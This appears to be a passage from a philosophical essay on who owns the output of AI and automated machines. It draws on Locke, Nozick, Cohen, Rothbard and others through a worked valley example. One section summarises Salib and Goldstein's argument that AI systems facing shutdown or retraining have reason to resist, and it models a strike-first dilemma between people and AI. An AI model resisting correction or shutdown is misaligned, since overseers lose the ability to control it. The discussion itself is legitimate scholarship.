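I think the trial court had already given the best answer, in response to Thaler's separate claim that the picture was a work made for hire.

That rule assumes a copyright exists for someone to claim, and the machine never had one to transfer. Accession, which gives the owner of a cow its calf, has the same limit because it applies only when there is something to own.

Abbott argues that if the machine had painted a physical canvas, Thaler would own the canvas. That is probably right, but owning the canvas would not let Thaler stop other people from copying the picture. He would need a copyright for that, and lawmakers grant copyrights to encourage people to create and can withhold them where that purpose is absent.

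People who use AI can still be authors, but how much they must do is unsettled. The US Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* despite more than 600 rounds of prompts, and Allen's lawsuit was pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). British law, as *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* explains, treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, which comes much closer to rewarding the machine's owner.

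A picture can be left free for everyone because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. Two people can't eat the same loaf, so somebody has to decide who gets Ada's food. But much of what AI systems produce, such as software, designs and drug formulas, is more like the picture. Even without copyright or a patent, the owner of the machines can control these products by keeping them secret, as Orphan, Inc. does with its diagnostic software.

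### What each factor adds

Economists call the extra output from adding one more machine, with everything else unchanged, the machine's *marginal product*. In competitive markets, firms pay about that much to use a machine, because a firm that paid less would lose it to a rival. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark argued that such a market gives each factor of production what it creates. If so, the owners of machines seem to have a claim to what the machines create.

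Suppose that Ada has 900 machines on 900 fenced acres, and that output depends on the number of machines M and acres T like this:

$$Y = 100\sqrt{M \times T}$$

With 900 machines and 900 acres, output is 90,000 units. One more machine would add about 50 units, and so would one more acre. Assigning 50 units to each machine and each acre gives 45,000 to the machines and 45,000 to the land, which together equal the total output. Under Locke's subtraction, the shares would have totaled 180,000 units, twice the output.

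Even if Clark is right, then, owning the machines would entitle Ada to only half the output. The other half is the return on the land. Now let the machines copy themselves until there are 3,600 of them on the same 900 acres:

| | 900 machines | 3,600 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Marginal product of a machine | 50 | 25 |
| Marginal product of an acre | 50 | 100 |
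| Return on all machines | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Return on all land | 45,000 | 90,000 |

The marginal product of each machine has halved, although the machines are as well built as before, and the marginal product of each acre has doubled, although the landowner did nothing. A thing's marginal product depends on how scarce the thing is relative to whatever people use with it, so it is a bad guide to what the owner deserves.

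A machine's contribution is also distinct from its owner's. The philosopher David Schweickart argues in *Against Capitalism* (1993) that providing capital often means only allowing people to use it, and that giving permission is not a productive activity. If Ada died and left her machines to a baby, their marginal product would stay at 50 units, but the baby would have contributed nothing. Defenders of returns to capital reply that owners save when they could have consumed. Ada did this when she gave up gathering to build the first machines, but it is harder to see much sacrifice in saving part of an income of 90,000 units a year.

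Marginal products are still useful as prices. A firm can use them to judge whether another machine is worth its cost, and they would work equally well for this if a public fund owned the machines and collected the rent.

### Two opposite conclusions about capital

In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler accepted that capital produces wealth just as labor does, and thought that it already produced about nine tenths of all wealth. In their view, justice requires paying people according to what they contribute through their work or property, and everyone has a right to take part in production. When most production comes from capital, people whose only asset is their labor can't take part to any useful extent. Kelso and Adler therefore wanted to spread ownership of capital to far more people instead of propping up wages.

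If each of the 100 people in the valley owned nine of the original 900 machines, each would receive 450 units a year from them, 45 times what a person used to gather. This is before deciding who gets the return on the land.

But paying people according to what their property contributes doesn't explain why the 99 should have any property. The right to take part in production has to explain that, and it is a claim about what people need to live decently and independently, whoever produced what. The Center for Economic and Social Justice advocates a current version of the proposal and says it would not deprive present owners of their property rights. The usual idea is to help people buy *new* capital with loans that they repay from its earnings. But if Ada's machines build their successors, the new capital is the increase of the old, and by accession it is already hers. Other people can buy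 it only if she agrees to sell or someone limits her right to the increase.

The economist David Ellerman, whose books include *Property and Contract in Economics*, rejects the premise that capital can earn anything by being productive. In his favorite example, a man rents a van and uses it to commit a robbery with his employee. A court would charge both men, but not the van, however much it helped, or the woman who rented it out, if she knew nothing. The employee couldn't escape the charge by saying that he had sold his labor and was only following instructions. Ellerman argues that only persons can be responsible for what happens, and that they can't transfer this responsibility by contract. He thinks the same principle should apply to lawful work. The people who work in a firm, including managers, are jointly responsible for its product, so they should own it and owe payment for everything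 they used up to make it.

This is a strong objection to the firm's title to the cars, but it is much less helpful when the firm has few workers or none. Suppose one person, Ben, runs the 900 machines and is responsible for the whole product. On Ellerman's view, he owns 90,000 units but owes the going rent of 45,000 for the machines and 45,000 for the land, so he keeps nothing. Ellerman's principle would give Ben control of production, which may matter a great deal, but nearly all the income would still go to whoever owns the machines and the land. If nobody runs the machines, there is no responsible person to own the product.

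### The wages that nobody pays any more

In *Automation Creates a New Kind of Collective Property*, Davis (2025), a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, asks who owns the money that used to pay workers when machines replace them and too few new jobs appear. He concludes that it is collective property and rejects the arguments business owners would make for keeping it. Governments could therefore use the money to fund basic incomes without violating anyone's property rights.

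His companion paper, *How to Pay for a Post-Work World*, calls this money the *displacement gain* and distinguishes it from ordinary profit. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each earning 10 units, and automation eliminates 20 jobs. If those 20 people find equally good jobs elsewhere, the payroll is still 1,000. The firms that automated may make more profit because they produce more cheaply, but there is no displacement gain. If the 20 never find work, the payroll falls to 800 and the displacement gain is 200.

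The distinction matters for the owners' case. They may say that they paid for the machines and took the risk. Davis can reply that the profit from higher productivity already rewards them for this, whether or not anyone remains unemployed. The further 200 depends on something that no single firm brought about, namely that the rest of the economy didn't create 20 more jobs. He also denies that the money belongs to the people lucky enough to still have jobs. His positive argument goes roughly as follows:

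1. The displacement gain exists only because some people are permanently out of work.
2. It is not the private property of business owners or of the remaining workers.
3. It is collective property, in which everyone has an equal interest.
4. People who have lost their work bear more of the burden of creating it.
5. So everyone should receive a basic income from it, and displaced workers should receive a larger one.

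If the 200 units are shared equally, each of the 100 people gets only 2. If all 200 units went to the 20 displaced workers, each would get back the 10 they lost. Whatever Davis gives to the other 80 people reduces how much of the lost wages he can replace.

The main problem comes earlier in the argument, because a saved cost is not a new asset. If a family stops taking taxis and buys a bicycle, the driver loses income, but the family already owned the money it would have spent on fares and needs no new title to keep it. An employer can say the same about wages. To answer, Davis needs to show either that workers had a claim on wages for jobs they no longer do or that the employer's title to the money always depended on paying it out. The distinction between displacement and productivity shows that the gain has a different cause from ordinary profit, but this isn't enough to show that it belongs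 to someone other than the employer.

The displacement gain can also be hard to trace. If competition forces the firms to cut their prices, the gain is spread among their customers. A government could still tax it back, but it would then be taxing consumers or incomes in general, and it would be hard to connect any particular payment with the claim that the government was only collecting what the public already owned.

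Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 either, since something that isn't private property might belong to no one. Davis needs to explain why the gain should go to the public rather than to whoever gets hold of it first. His appeal to the burden on displaced workers is more promising. If one group loses its livelihood through a change that makes everyone else richer, the winners may owe it compensation. But that is a duty to make up for a loss, and it could hold even if all the money belonged to the owners.

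Ada never employed anyone, so the valley has no displacement gain, and the other 99 would get nothing under Davis's argument. If she had once paid each of them 10 units a year and then replaced them all, his fund would be 990 units. That would restore their old incomes but would be only 1.1 percent of the output. An amount fixed by past wages becomes a smaller share of the output as the machines improve.

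### If the machines could own things

Every argument so far has assumed that somebody may own the machines. Accession applies to tools and animals, but not to beings that own themselves. Slave law in the American colonies, and later in the United States, ignored this limit. It treated the children of enslaved women as the property of the mother's owner, just as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The rule was monstrous because it applied to people, and tracing the mother's ownership more carefully could not have fixed it.

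If Ada's machines were persons with rights over themselves, they would be like Locke's servant rather than his horse, and she would have to hire them. The labor argument, which barely applied when humans did so little of the work, would apply again because the machines would own their labor and do nearly all of it. It would support their claim over those of Ada and the 99. Whether any AI system does or could own itself is a question about minds and moral status, and being good at making things doesn't answer it.

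In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages if they outperform people at most valuable tasks and pursue goals of their own. The systems would not have to be conscious. Corporations, which nobody takes to be conscious, already have these rights.

Their reason is human safety. Under present law, an AI company owns its systems and may shut down or retrain any whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. In a made-up example, each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, but if only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

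Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AI systems down wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't credibly commit to keeping it as the systems grow more capable. Ordinary trade might solve it, because each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and both sides gain. People could offer computing power, for example, in exchange for a cure for a disease. If continued trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff rises from 3 to 8, while the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner stays at 4. Trade requires property rights, because a system that can't keep what it earns has no reason to trade. Fines and damages can also deter a system that owns property, because it has something to lose.

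With these payoffs, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are no panacea.

The obvious objection is that self-owning AI systems would soon own nearly everything, because they could copy themselves, work without sleep and save almost all they earned. If they began with 1 percent of all wealth and their wealth grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 2 percent, they would hold 90 percent after 42 years. Comparing them to corporations does little to answer the objection, because a corporation's wealth ultimately belongs to people through its shareholders, and a self-owning AI system would have none.

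Salib and Goldstein answer part of this worry with comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 1,000 designs or 1,000 meals, and a person can produce 1 design or 10 meals. To make a meal, the system gives up one design, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the person sells meals to the system for half a design each, both gain, even though the system is better at both tasks. But this argument holds only while the system's time is scarce. If running another copy of the system costs less than a person needs to live on, the trade may continue at a wage too low to keep the person alive.

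That would also weaken the case for safety. If trade with people were worth only half a unit to the AI systems, peace would be worth 3.5 to them and a successful attack 4, so the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many assume, and they think AI systems are less likely than it seems to use their contract rights to gain dangerous power. Neither point limits how much the systems could own.

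If people grant AI systems property rights for the sake of safety, they can also limit what the systems own. A legislature could let AI systems earn and spend money but not buy land, or tax their holdings above some level, if that kept the peace better than unlimited ownership. Such limits would be much harder to justify to AI systems that owned themselves, because they could ask, as Ada's neighbors do, why someone else's claim to the land should leave them with so little.

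## What an appropriator owes to everyone else

Ada's neighbors can object to her fence without settling who or what made the 90,000 units, because the fence keeps them off land that used to feed them. Most defenders of private property accept some *proviso*, a condition that an appropriation must meet with respect to everyone else. To apply one, they usually need a *baseline*, a situation to compare with people's actual situation, because people can be worse off only relative to some alternative. A few libertarians accept no proviso. As the philosopher Russell explains, they hold that people too poor to control any property still fully own themselves.

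### "Enough, and as good"

Under Locke's labor argument, a person gains title "at least where" enough and as good remains for others. In his example, a man who drinks from a river harms nobody, because a whole river of the same water is left for everyone else. Locke thought the same was true of land, as long as there was plenty of it.

Most readers take Locke's "enough and as good" clause as a condition of ownership, so that a person who leaves too little for others doesn't own what he takes. Waldron thinks Locke meant something weaker, and Layman (2015) sets out his case in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*. On this reading, the words "at least where" make leaving enough sufficient for ownership but leave open what happens when too little remains. A few paragraphs later, Locke considers the objection that anyone could then take as much as he liked. He replies only that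 a person may take what he can use before it spoils, which would be odd if he had just required people to leave enough for others. Such a duty could also require people to starve in a famine, although Locke puts self-preservation first.

On Waldron's reading, Ada has to do little beyond avoiding waste. She can't eat 90,000 units a year, but her machines could make goods that don't spoil.

Layman finds Waldron's case compelling but admits it has won few converts. Locke says that in the early ages of plenty nobody had reason to complain about other people's holdings, which suggests that people later had reason to. Layman's solution is that a distribution can respect everyone's rights and still be morally bad. Locke's natural law aims at people's "preservation", and Layman argues that this includes independence from other people's arbitrary power as well as food and shelter. Large holdings can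 produce enough to feed everyone while still leaving most people in the power of a few.

Waldron's reading also leaves the 99 a right of charity. In section 42 of the *First Treatise*, as the notes from Pomona College quote it, Locke gives a person with no other means to subsist "a title to so much out of another's plenty" as will prevent extreme want. This right doesn't depend on Ada's kindness or on how she got the land, but it covers only extreme want. If a person in the valley needs 3 units a year to survive, each of the 99 is 2 short and Ada owes 198 units. If 1 unit is enough to survive on, she owes nothing. Locke also says there that a rich man may not use someone's need to make him a vassal, so Ada couldn't demand obedience in return for the food.

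Locke also thought that enclosing land could leave other people with more of it. Someone who lives better on ten enclosed acres than on a hundred wild ones, he wrote, "may truly be said to give ninety acres to mankind". Each of the valley's 1,000 acres gave about 1 unit when everyone gathered. Ada's fenced land gives 100 units an acre, so a tenth of an acre would replace the 10 units she used to gather. If she had fenced only that much, she would have freed almost ten acres for her neighbors, but she fenced 900. Locke's argument depends on people wanting fewer acres when they get more from each one, but if machines make each acre a hundred times more valuable, the machines' owner has a strong reason to want more land.

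### Why a strict proviso undoes every earlier taking

A strict proviso requires an appropriator to leave everyone else the chance to take something just as good. Ada's fence fails this test because it leaves 100 acres for 99 people, about one acre each instead of the previous ten.

The trouble is that a strict proviso condemns nearly everyone else as well. Nozick gives an argument that runs backward from the moment when land runs short:

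1. Z is the first person who finds too little good land left to appropriate.
2. Y took the last good piece. That deprived Z of the chance, so Y's taking broke the proviso.
3. X took the piece before Y's. That left Y with nothing Y could permissibly take, so X's taking broke the proviso too.
4. The same reasoning disqualifies W, V and everyone before them, back to A, who fenced the first field.

So if the proviso fails today, nobody ever satisfied it. A may have enclosed one field in an empty continent, but A still started the series of appropriations that ended with Z. The fact that land was plentiful at the time doesn't help if "others" includes people not yet born. Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, says most theorists think it does, and he collects half a dozen philosophers' verdicts that land appropriation can never, or almost never, meet Locke's condition. One of them, Judith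 Thomson, points out that in a finite world "every taking leaves less for others". Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts the consequence and argues that the proviso leaves natural resources unowned. That would rule out Ada's title to the land, along with any title her neighbors might want to plots of their own.

Nozick stops the argument at its first step. When Y takes land, Z loses the chance to *appropriate* land and may also lose the chance to *use* land that used to be open. Nozick counts only the second loss as a harm. If Z can still graze a cow on some unfenced meadow, Y has done nothing wrong, and the argument cannot be extended back to X.

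The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986) noticed that this weaker condition is still too strong for Nozick's purposes. Taken alone, it forbids enclosing *all* the common land if some people end up with none, which has happened in the kind of society Nozick defends. Most owners' claims survive because of a clause Nozick adds two pages later. It allows a person whose taking would otherwise break the proviso to go ahead after compensating the others enough to leave them no worse off than if the thing had stayed open to everyone.

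### What compensation costs Ada

Compensation need not be a payment. In one of Cohen's examples, someone encloses a public beach, charges a dollar a day and picks up the litter every night. If every visitor prefers the clean beach at a dollar to the dirty one for free, the enclosure meets Nozick's condition.

Ada's machines do not benefit her neighbors, so she has to compensate them. Nozick's baseline is the 10 units that each of the 99 would have had on open land. She therefore owes them a total of 891 units a year, about 1 percent of her output, to restore their old incomes. If she pays this, her fence is legitimate under Nozick's theory.

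The payment depends on what the land yielded to people gathering by hand, so it stays the same however productive the machines become. If they made 900,000 units, Ada would still owe 891, about 0.1 percent of their output. Population growth would also hardly change the total if the land could never yield more than 1,000 units to gatherers. With 200 people, each would have had 5 units. Ada would then owe about 900 in total, and each neighbor would get half as much as before.

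Nozick applies the proviso for as long as someone owns a thing, not only when he acquires it. The owner of one water hole among many in a desert may charge what he likes, but not if all the others dry up, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Similarly, the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. Nozick insists that these limits are part of the property right itself, so nobody has to override the right in an emergency.

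But he exempts a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The chemicals are still easy to get, so the researcher has taken nothing that patients would otherwise have had. Ada's land is like the water hole, but her machines are like the drug, at least if they are made of common materials, and her neighbors can't complain that she won't share them.

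When there are many owners, it is harder to say which of them must compensate a newcomer. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, imagines two people with 15 units of land each, of whom A sells 8 units to B for wine and drinks it. A newcomer then arrives who is entitled to 10 units. A has 7 left and needs 5 to live, so A can spare only 2 and B would have to supply the other 8, although she worked hard for the 8 she bought from A. Nozick would let the market compensate the newcomer through the goods and jobs that a productive economy offers. Varden objects that a landowner can't discharge a personal duty by pointing to what other people do. If one generous owner gives every newcomer a job, this doesn't settle what the other owners owe. She adds that newcomers have only their labor to bargain with, so the owners largely decide what counts as compensation. Once machines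 do the work, newcomers can no longer bargain with their labor.

### Worse off than what?

Nozick admits that the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. In practice, he compares people's situation with only one alternative, in which the land stays open and nobody organizes its use. Cohen's main objection is that other alternatives matter too. Suppose two people, A and B, each get 10 bushels a year from common land. A encloses all of it and hires B for 11 bushels. Because A is a good organizer, the land now yields 30.

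| What might have happened | A gets | B gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The land stays open | 10 | 10 |
| A encloses it, as in fact happens | 19 | 11 |
| B encloses it and organizes equally well | 11 | 19 |
| B encloses it and organizes better | 22 | 14 |

A satisfies Nozick's proviso, which compares only the first two rows. But B could have enclosed the land instead, and may have held back out of consideration for A. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". Both people do better in the last row than they actually do, yet the proviso still allows A to keep B off the land. A doesn't even need any talent. If B is the only good organizer, A can enclose the land, hire B to run everything for 11 bushels, and keep the gain that B created. Ada isn't in this position because she built her machines, but someone who inherited them and the land would be.

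Cohen also notices that an enclosure can go against B's will as much as a tax can. Nozick would call it unjust to tax B for a health scheme he doesn't want, even if it benefits him. Yet Nozick lets A fence off land that B was using, against B's wishes, as long as B ends up no worse off.

This shows that Nozick's baseline is arbitrary, but Cohen has trouble supplying a better one. Almost any economic system leaves somebody worse off than they would have been under some reasonable alternative. A proviso that counted all the reasonable alternatives would therefore rule out almost every system, including socialism, and Cohen concludes that we should give up testing systems this way. He thinks John Rawls's difference principle does better because it compares positions instead of particular people. It requires that the worst-off group, whoever they are, do at least as well as the worst-off group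 would under any other arrangement. Ada's 891 units would fail that test if she could pay her neighbors 500 units each with the machines running just as well.

Schmidtz, who is much friendlier to appropriation, also asks "compared to what?" but reaches a different answer. He argues that early appropriators had hard lives and latecomers got most of the benefit, though philosophers write as if the first people to arrive took the best things and left the scraps. He invites readers to compare their lives with those of the Jamestown settlers in 1607. Taking land leaves less for others to take, but it usually creates far more goods that they can get by trade.

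Schmidtz also denies that the commons would have stayed as it was. On some Pacific reefs, fishermen pour bleach into the water to suffocate fish and make them float up, which also kills the coral. A fisherman who holds back saves nothing for his children, because the next one will bleach the reef anyway, so someone has to be able to keep people out. In the Cayman Islands, a company began raising green turtles in 1968, when by some estimates only three to five thousand were left in the wild. More than half of the farm's hatchlings reached adulthood, compared with as few as one in a thousand in nature. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso can *require* people to take it out of the commons.

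Schmidtz's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every taking is a loss to others, but it gives less support to Ada's claim. Her neighbors gathered 10 units each year after year, and nothing suggests that they were ruining the land. Even on the reefs, Schmidtz says, the important thing is that someone restricts access, and the fishermen could do that as a group. His argument supports some right to exclude without showing that Ada should hold it.

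Automation causes more trouble for his claim about latecomers. The descendants of people who arrived too late to claim land in America got refrigerators and long lives mainly by working for owners and buying from them, which they could do because they had something owners wanted. Ada's neighbors have nothing to offer that her machines don't make more cheaply, so they don't benefit from the great increase in goods that people can get by trade. Schmidtz might answer that we should judge the rules of appropriation as a whole, since a useful set of rules may allow some appropriations that look arbitrary. That is fair, but his defense then depends on what the rules do for people over time, and rules that enriched latecomers while owners needed workers could impoverish them once owners no longer do.

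The baseline also depends on what people know. Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, points out that a mountain full of ore wasn't a source of iron until someone discovered iron, so a discovery changes what earlier appropriators took and what they left. Ada left her neighbors 100 acres. That is a disaster if they gather by hand, but with machines like hers the land would yield 10,000 units, about 101 for each neighbor, which is ten times what they had before she built the fence. Whether she left "enough" therefore depends on whether her neighbors may copy her design.

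| What the 99 might have had instead | Units each | What Ada would owe in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open land and no machines | 10 | 891 |
| The remaining tenth, with machines like Ada's | 101 | 9,901 |
| An equal part of everything the valley now yields | 901 | 89,099 |

Each row subtracts the 1 unit that every neighbor still gathers. The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, even though the facts about the fence are the same in all three rows.

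Nozick would choose the first row because Ada's neighbors never had her machines. The second row would make her share knowledge that she worked to get, and Varden thinks a Lockean can't easily demand that, since it would put Ada's labor at other people's service. But Nozick's view of patents gives the second row some support, because he thinks they should expire at about the time someone else would have made the same invention. If a neighbor would have built similar machines within five years, Ada could not use a patent to stop the neighbors from building their own from the sixth year on. Publishing the design might give them more than paying the 891 units would, and it might cost her less. The third row amounts to equal division, which needs a separate argument that each person starts with an equal claim.

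### When nobody will buy a person's labor

Unlike Ada, a firm that replaces its drivers with software doesn't fence anything off. Nozick says explicitly that his proviso doesn't cover competition. If I gather materials, make what you make and sell it for less, you are worse off, but I haven't wronged you.

This is plausible, because sellers have no right to their customers. Suppose the valley's land is still open, and Ada's neighbors gather 10 units each and earn another 5 by weaving baskets for one another. If Ada's machines, on a small plot nobody else wants, make better baskets, the weavers lose the 5 units. Giving them a right to compensation would mean that the first basket maker may tax the second.

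Sam Duncan, in *Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations*, argues that inventors must compensate the people their inventions put out of work or give up their claims to those inventions. He starts from Locke's labor theory of property, which he reads as letting inventors claim their ideas only if nobody ends up significantly worse off. A Harry Potter novel meets this condition because people who dislike it needn't read it, but the digital camera fails it because it led to mass layoffs at Kodak and devastated Rochester, New York, where the company had concentrated its production. Self-driving trucks could also put long-haul drivers out of work.

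He thinks a universal basic income falls short in two ways. The usual proposals would fund it from general taxes, so the people who profit from an invention would bear no special burden. And $1,000 a month is too little, because it would replace only a quarter of the income of a driver who had earned $48,000 a year.

Duncan is right that someone who cites Locke to claim an invention should also accept Locke's conditions. But he treats the invention and the *right to exclude others from it* as the same thing, and only the second is property. A patent on the digital sensor stops other firms from making it. Without a patent, more firms would have made digital cameras, the cameras would have been cheaper, and film would probably have disappeared sooner. The workers in Rochester lost their jobs because of the invention, and the patent may even have delayed those losses. A proviso on property can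 limit what an owner keeps from other people, but it is much harder to see how it could make the owner pay for a loss that would have been just as large without the property right.

Eric Mack's proviso may do better, because it concerns what people can still do rather than what they earn. In *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), he argues that owning yourself includes a claim against certain uses of other people's property. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, states the rule that nobody may severely disable other people's "world-interactive powers", meaning their ability to use their talents on the world around them. A carpenter's skill, for example, is a skill with wood. If other people own all the wood and won't let her use any, she can hardly exercise that skill, even though she still has her hands.

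By this standard, competition alone wrongs nobody, since a weaver undercut by a machine can still weave for herself and her friends. But Mack applies his rule to whole systems of property as well as to single acts. Where owners hold nearly everything useful, most people use their powers on the world through a job or through things they buy with wages. If nobody will hire them, a system that once left them plenty to do may shut them out, even though no owner has done anything new. A basic income would help, since the carpenter could buy wood with it, but food delivered to her door would not. Mack's rule therefore gives Ada's neighbors a reason to want land or materials as well as 9 units a year.

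The rule is vague about how much is enough. Ada's neighbors can still gather on an acre each, and it isn't obvious whether losing nine tenths of their land severely disables them. Mack doesn't want to use particular features of the natural world as the baseline, but Rodgers argues that he has to rely on them more than he hopes. To know whether a fence has disabled a farmer, we need some idea of what she could have done on the land without the fence.

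*The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critical article with almost the same title as Mack's, argues that self-ownership can't support any such rule. In *On Mack on Locke on Property*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne makes the related point that people could fully own themselves even if natural resources stayed in the commons forever. He thinks the right to appropriate must come from something other than self-ownership. If so, the limits on appropriation may have the same source, and people who reject Mack's rich idea of self-ownership can still accept a proviso.

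Displaced workers have a better argument than a right to customers, and it uses Nozick's own premises. Suppose Ada fences the 900 acres before she has any machines, and hires the other 99 people to farm them for 12 units each. They would have had 10 each on open land, so the fence meets Nozick's proviso. Then she builds the machines and dismisses everyone, and they go back to the unfenced tenth, where they get 1 unit each. They had no right to the jobs, but their wages compensated them for the fence, and that compensation has now stopped. If Ada stops buying their labor, she can't also keep them off the land without paying them. Similarly, if every other water hole dries up, the owner of the last one may no longer control it as he did before, even though he did nothing wrong by owning it.

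The workers would receive less under this argument than under Duncan's. Ada owes each of them 9 units, enough to bring them back to 10, for a total of 891. To replace their lost wages, she would have to pay 11 each, or 1,089. Different people would also have to pay. Duncan would charge whoever profits from the invention, whereas a claim based on lost access to land is against whoever holds the land and other natural resources. A software firm in a rented office might owe very little, while the owner of the mine that supplies its metals might owe a good deal.

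The valley also makes Nozick's proviso look more generous than it would be in the real world. A hundred people could live by gathering on its 1,000 acres, but billions couldn't live that way on Earth. Nozick himself says his baseline is so low, compared with what an economy with private property produces, that only a catastrophe would violate the proviso. Cohen argues that Nozick would have to say that people whose labor isn't worth buying may die, but that they would have died in the state of nature anyway. This applied to a small group while most people could find work, but it could apply to most of humanity if machines did nearly all the work.

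For this reason, Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, sets the minimum differently. He imagines five people swimming from a wreck toward an island full of coconuts. Bill arrives first, fences the whole island, and lets the others ashore only if they agree to terrible terms, such as becoming his slaves. Nye concludes that owners must help people escape destitution if they can do so fairly easily and if their wealth traces back to an appropriation that left those people too little to escape it. He applies this duty to the high earners who have gained most from AI, and would have them fulfill it through taxes or by giving workers more power.

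Nye's version protects people even in a crowded world, because it doesn't depend on whether displaced workers would have done well on open land. It doesn't give anyone a right to customers, because it counts what people need and not what they used to earn. If it takes 20 units a year to escape destitution in the valley, Ada owes each neighbor 19, or 1,881 units in all, about 2 percent of her output. The weakness of Nye's version is that the duty depends rather little on the appropriation. Most people would say Bill has to let the swimmers ashore even if he had bought the island honestly from someone who made it out of sand. That makes Nye's proviso look much like Locke's right of charity with a higher minimum.

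Whichever figure is right, payment leaves Ada in charge of the machines. Cohen remarks that followers of Nozick tend to omit from the comparison what it is like to live under someone else's direction, which is strange for people who care so much about liberty. A neighbor who gathers 10 units on open land has the same income as one who gets 9 of 10 units from Ada, but Ada can threaten to stop paying the second neighbor. Under Nozick's theory, her title fails if she stops, but somebody must then be able to take down the fence. Layman's reading of Locke is more useful here than the sums. On that reading, once a few people hold nearly everything, everyone has a duty to accept a common government that can secure people's independence as well as their living. In the valley, that government would need enough power to collect 891 units from someone who owns all the machines.

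## First appropriation as a complete title

Ada could refuse to make any of these payments, arguing that she owes nobody anything for the land. Several libertarians hold that whoever first takes or finds an unowned thing owns it outright, with no duty to leave enough for others or to compensate them. If they are right and the valley was unowned, Ada may keep all 90,000 units and decide alone what the machines do next, while her neighbors live on the 1 unit each can still gather. These libertarians disagree about what the first taker must do to get the title, which affects whether machines can do it for her.

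### What counts as being first

Murray Rothbard, an economist who helped to found modern American libertarianism, argues that the first person to use an unowned resource becomes its owner. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* (Mises Institute), he says Columbus could not have owned a continent just by landing on it and claiming it. He would have had to clear the land, graze it or put it to some other use. The land would then belong to him and his heirs forever, even if they left it idle. In *When Is a Land Title Criminal?* (Mises Daily), Rothbard compares idle land to a watch its owner keeps in a desk drawer. Under his rule, radio frequencies also belong to the first broadcasters to use them, and fishing grounds to the first people who fish them.

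Rothbard drops Locke's condition about leaving "enough, and as good", and Quiggin (2016), in *Homesteading*, complains that he does little more than treat this as self-evident. Rothbard does have one argument against the view that land belongs to everyone. Nobody can make anything without some part of nature, if only a place to stand, so he thinks people who can't own land can't own the fruits of their labor either. But a tenant farmer owns the wheat he grows on someone else's field, and Rothbard has no objection to renting. The farmer needs only the use of the field for a season, which is much less than a permanent title.

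Rothbard's rule used to limit ownership to the land that available labor could use. Any land beyond that, he says, stays unowned until somebody uses it. Crusoe may claim the whole island, but Friday can settle any part that Crusoe hasn't worked. Whether machines remove this limit depends on whose work counts. In the Mises Institute's *The Great Fiction*, Rothbard's follower Hans-Hermann Hoppe gives people the places they put to use "by means of" their bodies. Taken literally, this excludes whatever Ada's machines do by themselves. Rothbard is less strict, since he lets an oil company own the field it discovers and drills. If a company can establish a title with drilling rigs and hired crews, it is hard to see why Ada can't with robots. Her title would then reach as far as her machines can work, and that reach could grow as they copy themselves.

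The economist Israel Kirzner offers a reason why a finder should owe nothing. Under his "finders-keepers" rule, as the Mercatus Center's page on *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* quotes it, an unowned thing belongs to the first person who discovers that it is available and valuable and takes possession of it. FEE, a free-market foundation, explains that the opportunity did not exist in any economic sense before anyone noticed it, so the discoverer created it from nothing. Many people think that we own what we bring into existence, and on this view the discovery takes nothing from anyone else. Vallentyne's *On Original Appropriation* (2007) accepts that a real creator would not have to satisfy a proviso, but denies that discoverers often create the resources they find.

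In the valley, Kirzner's argument covers less than Ada needs. She discovered what machines could do with the land, but everyone already knew that those 900 acres could feed gatherers, so she can claim to have created at most the additional 89,100 units. She also has to have noticed the opportunity herself. The economist Richard Ebeling, in a summary that the Mercatus Center quotes, describes a discovered opportunity as something that didn't exist until "a human mind" saw it. If Ada's prospecting software finds a seam of ore while she is asleep, no human mind has seen it. She might reply that she had noticed how profitable such software would be. But then the single idea of sending out machines to look for things would make her the owner of everything they ever found.

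The philosopher Jan Narveson bases ownership on freedom from interference. As Widerquist explains in *The Problem of Property*, Narveson thinks the first person to use a thing owns it because latecomers would interfere with what that person is already doing. In his view, keeping latecomers away doesn't interfere with them, because it only prevents them from starting something. Owners therefore owe nothing even to a "starveling" who must accept whatever job they offer. A machine carrying out Ada's plan could easily establish this kind of title for her, and the title would extend as far as the plan did.

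Widerquist objects to Narveson's standard with the case of a baby born in a vacant lot just as someone builds a high wall around the lot. The child had no plans to leave, so by that standard the wall, and any spikes and guards added later, only prevent him from leaving and do him no wrong. The same reasoning would justify taxes. Governments claimed the power to tax before any living owner acquired anything, so a tax only prevents people from having untaxed property.

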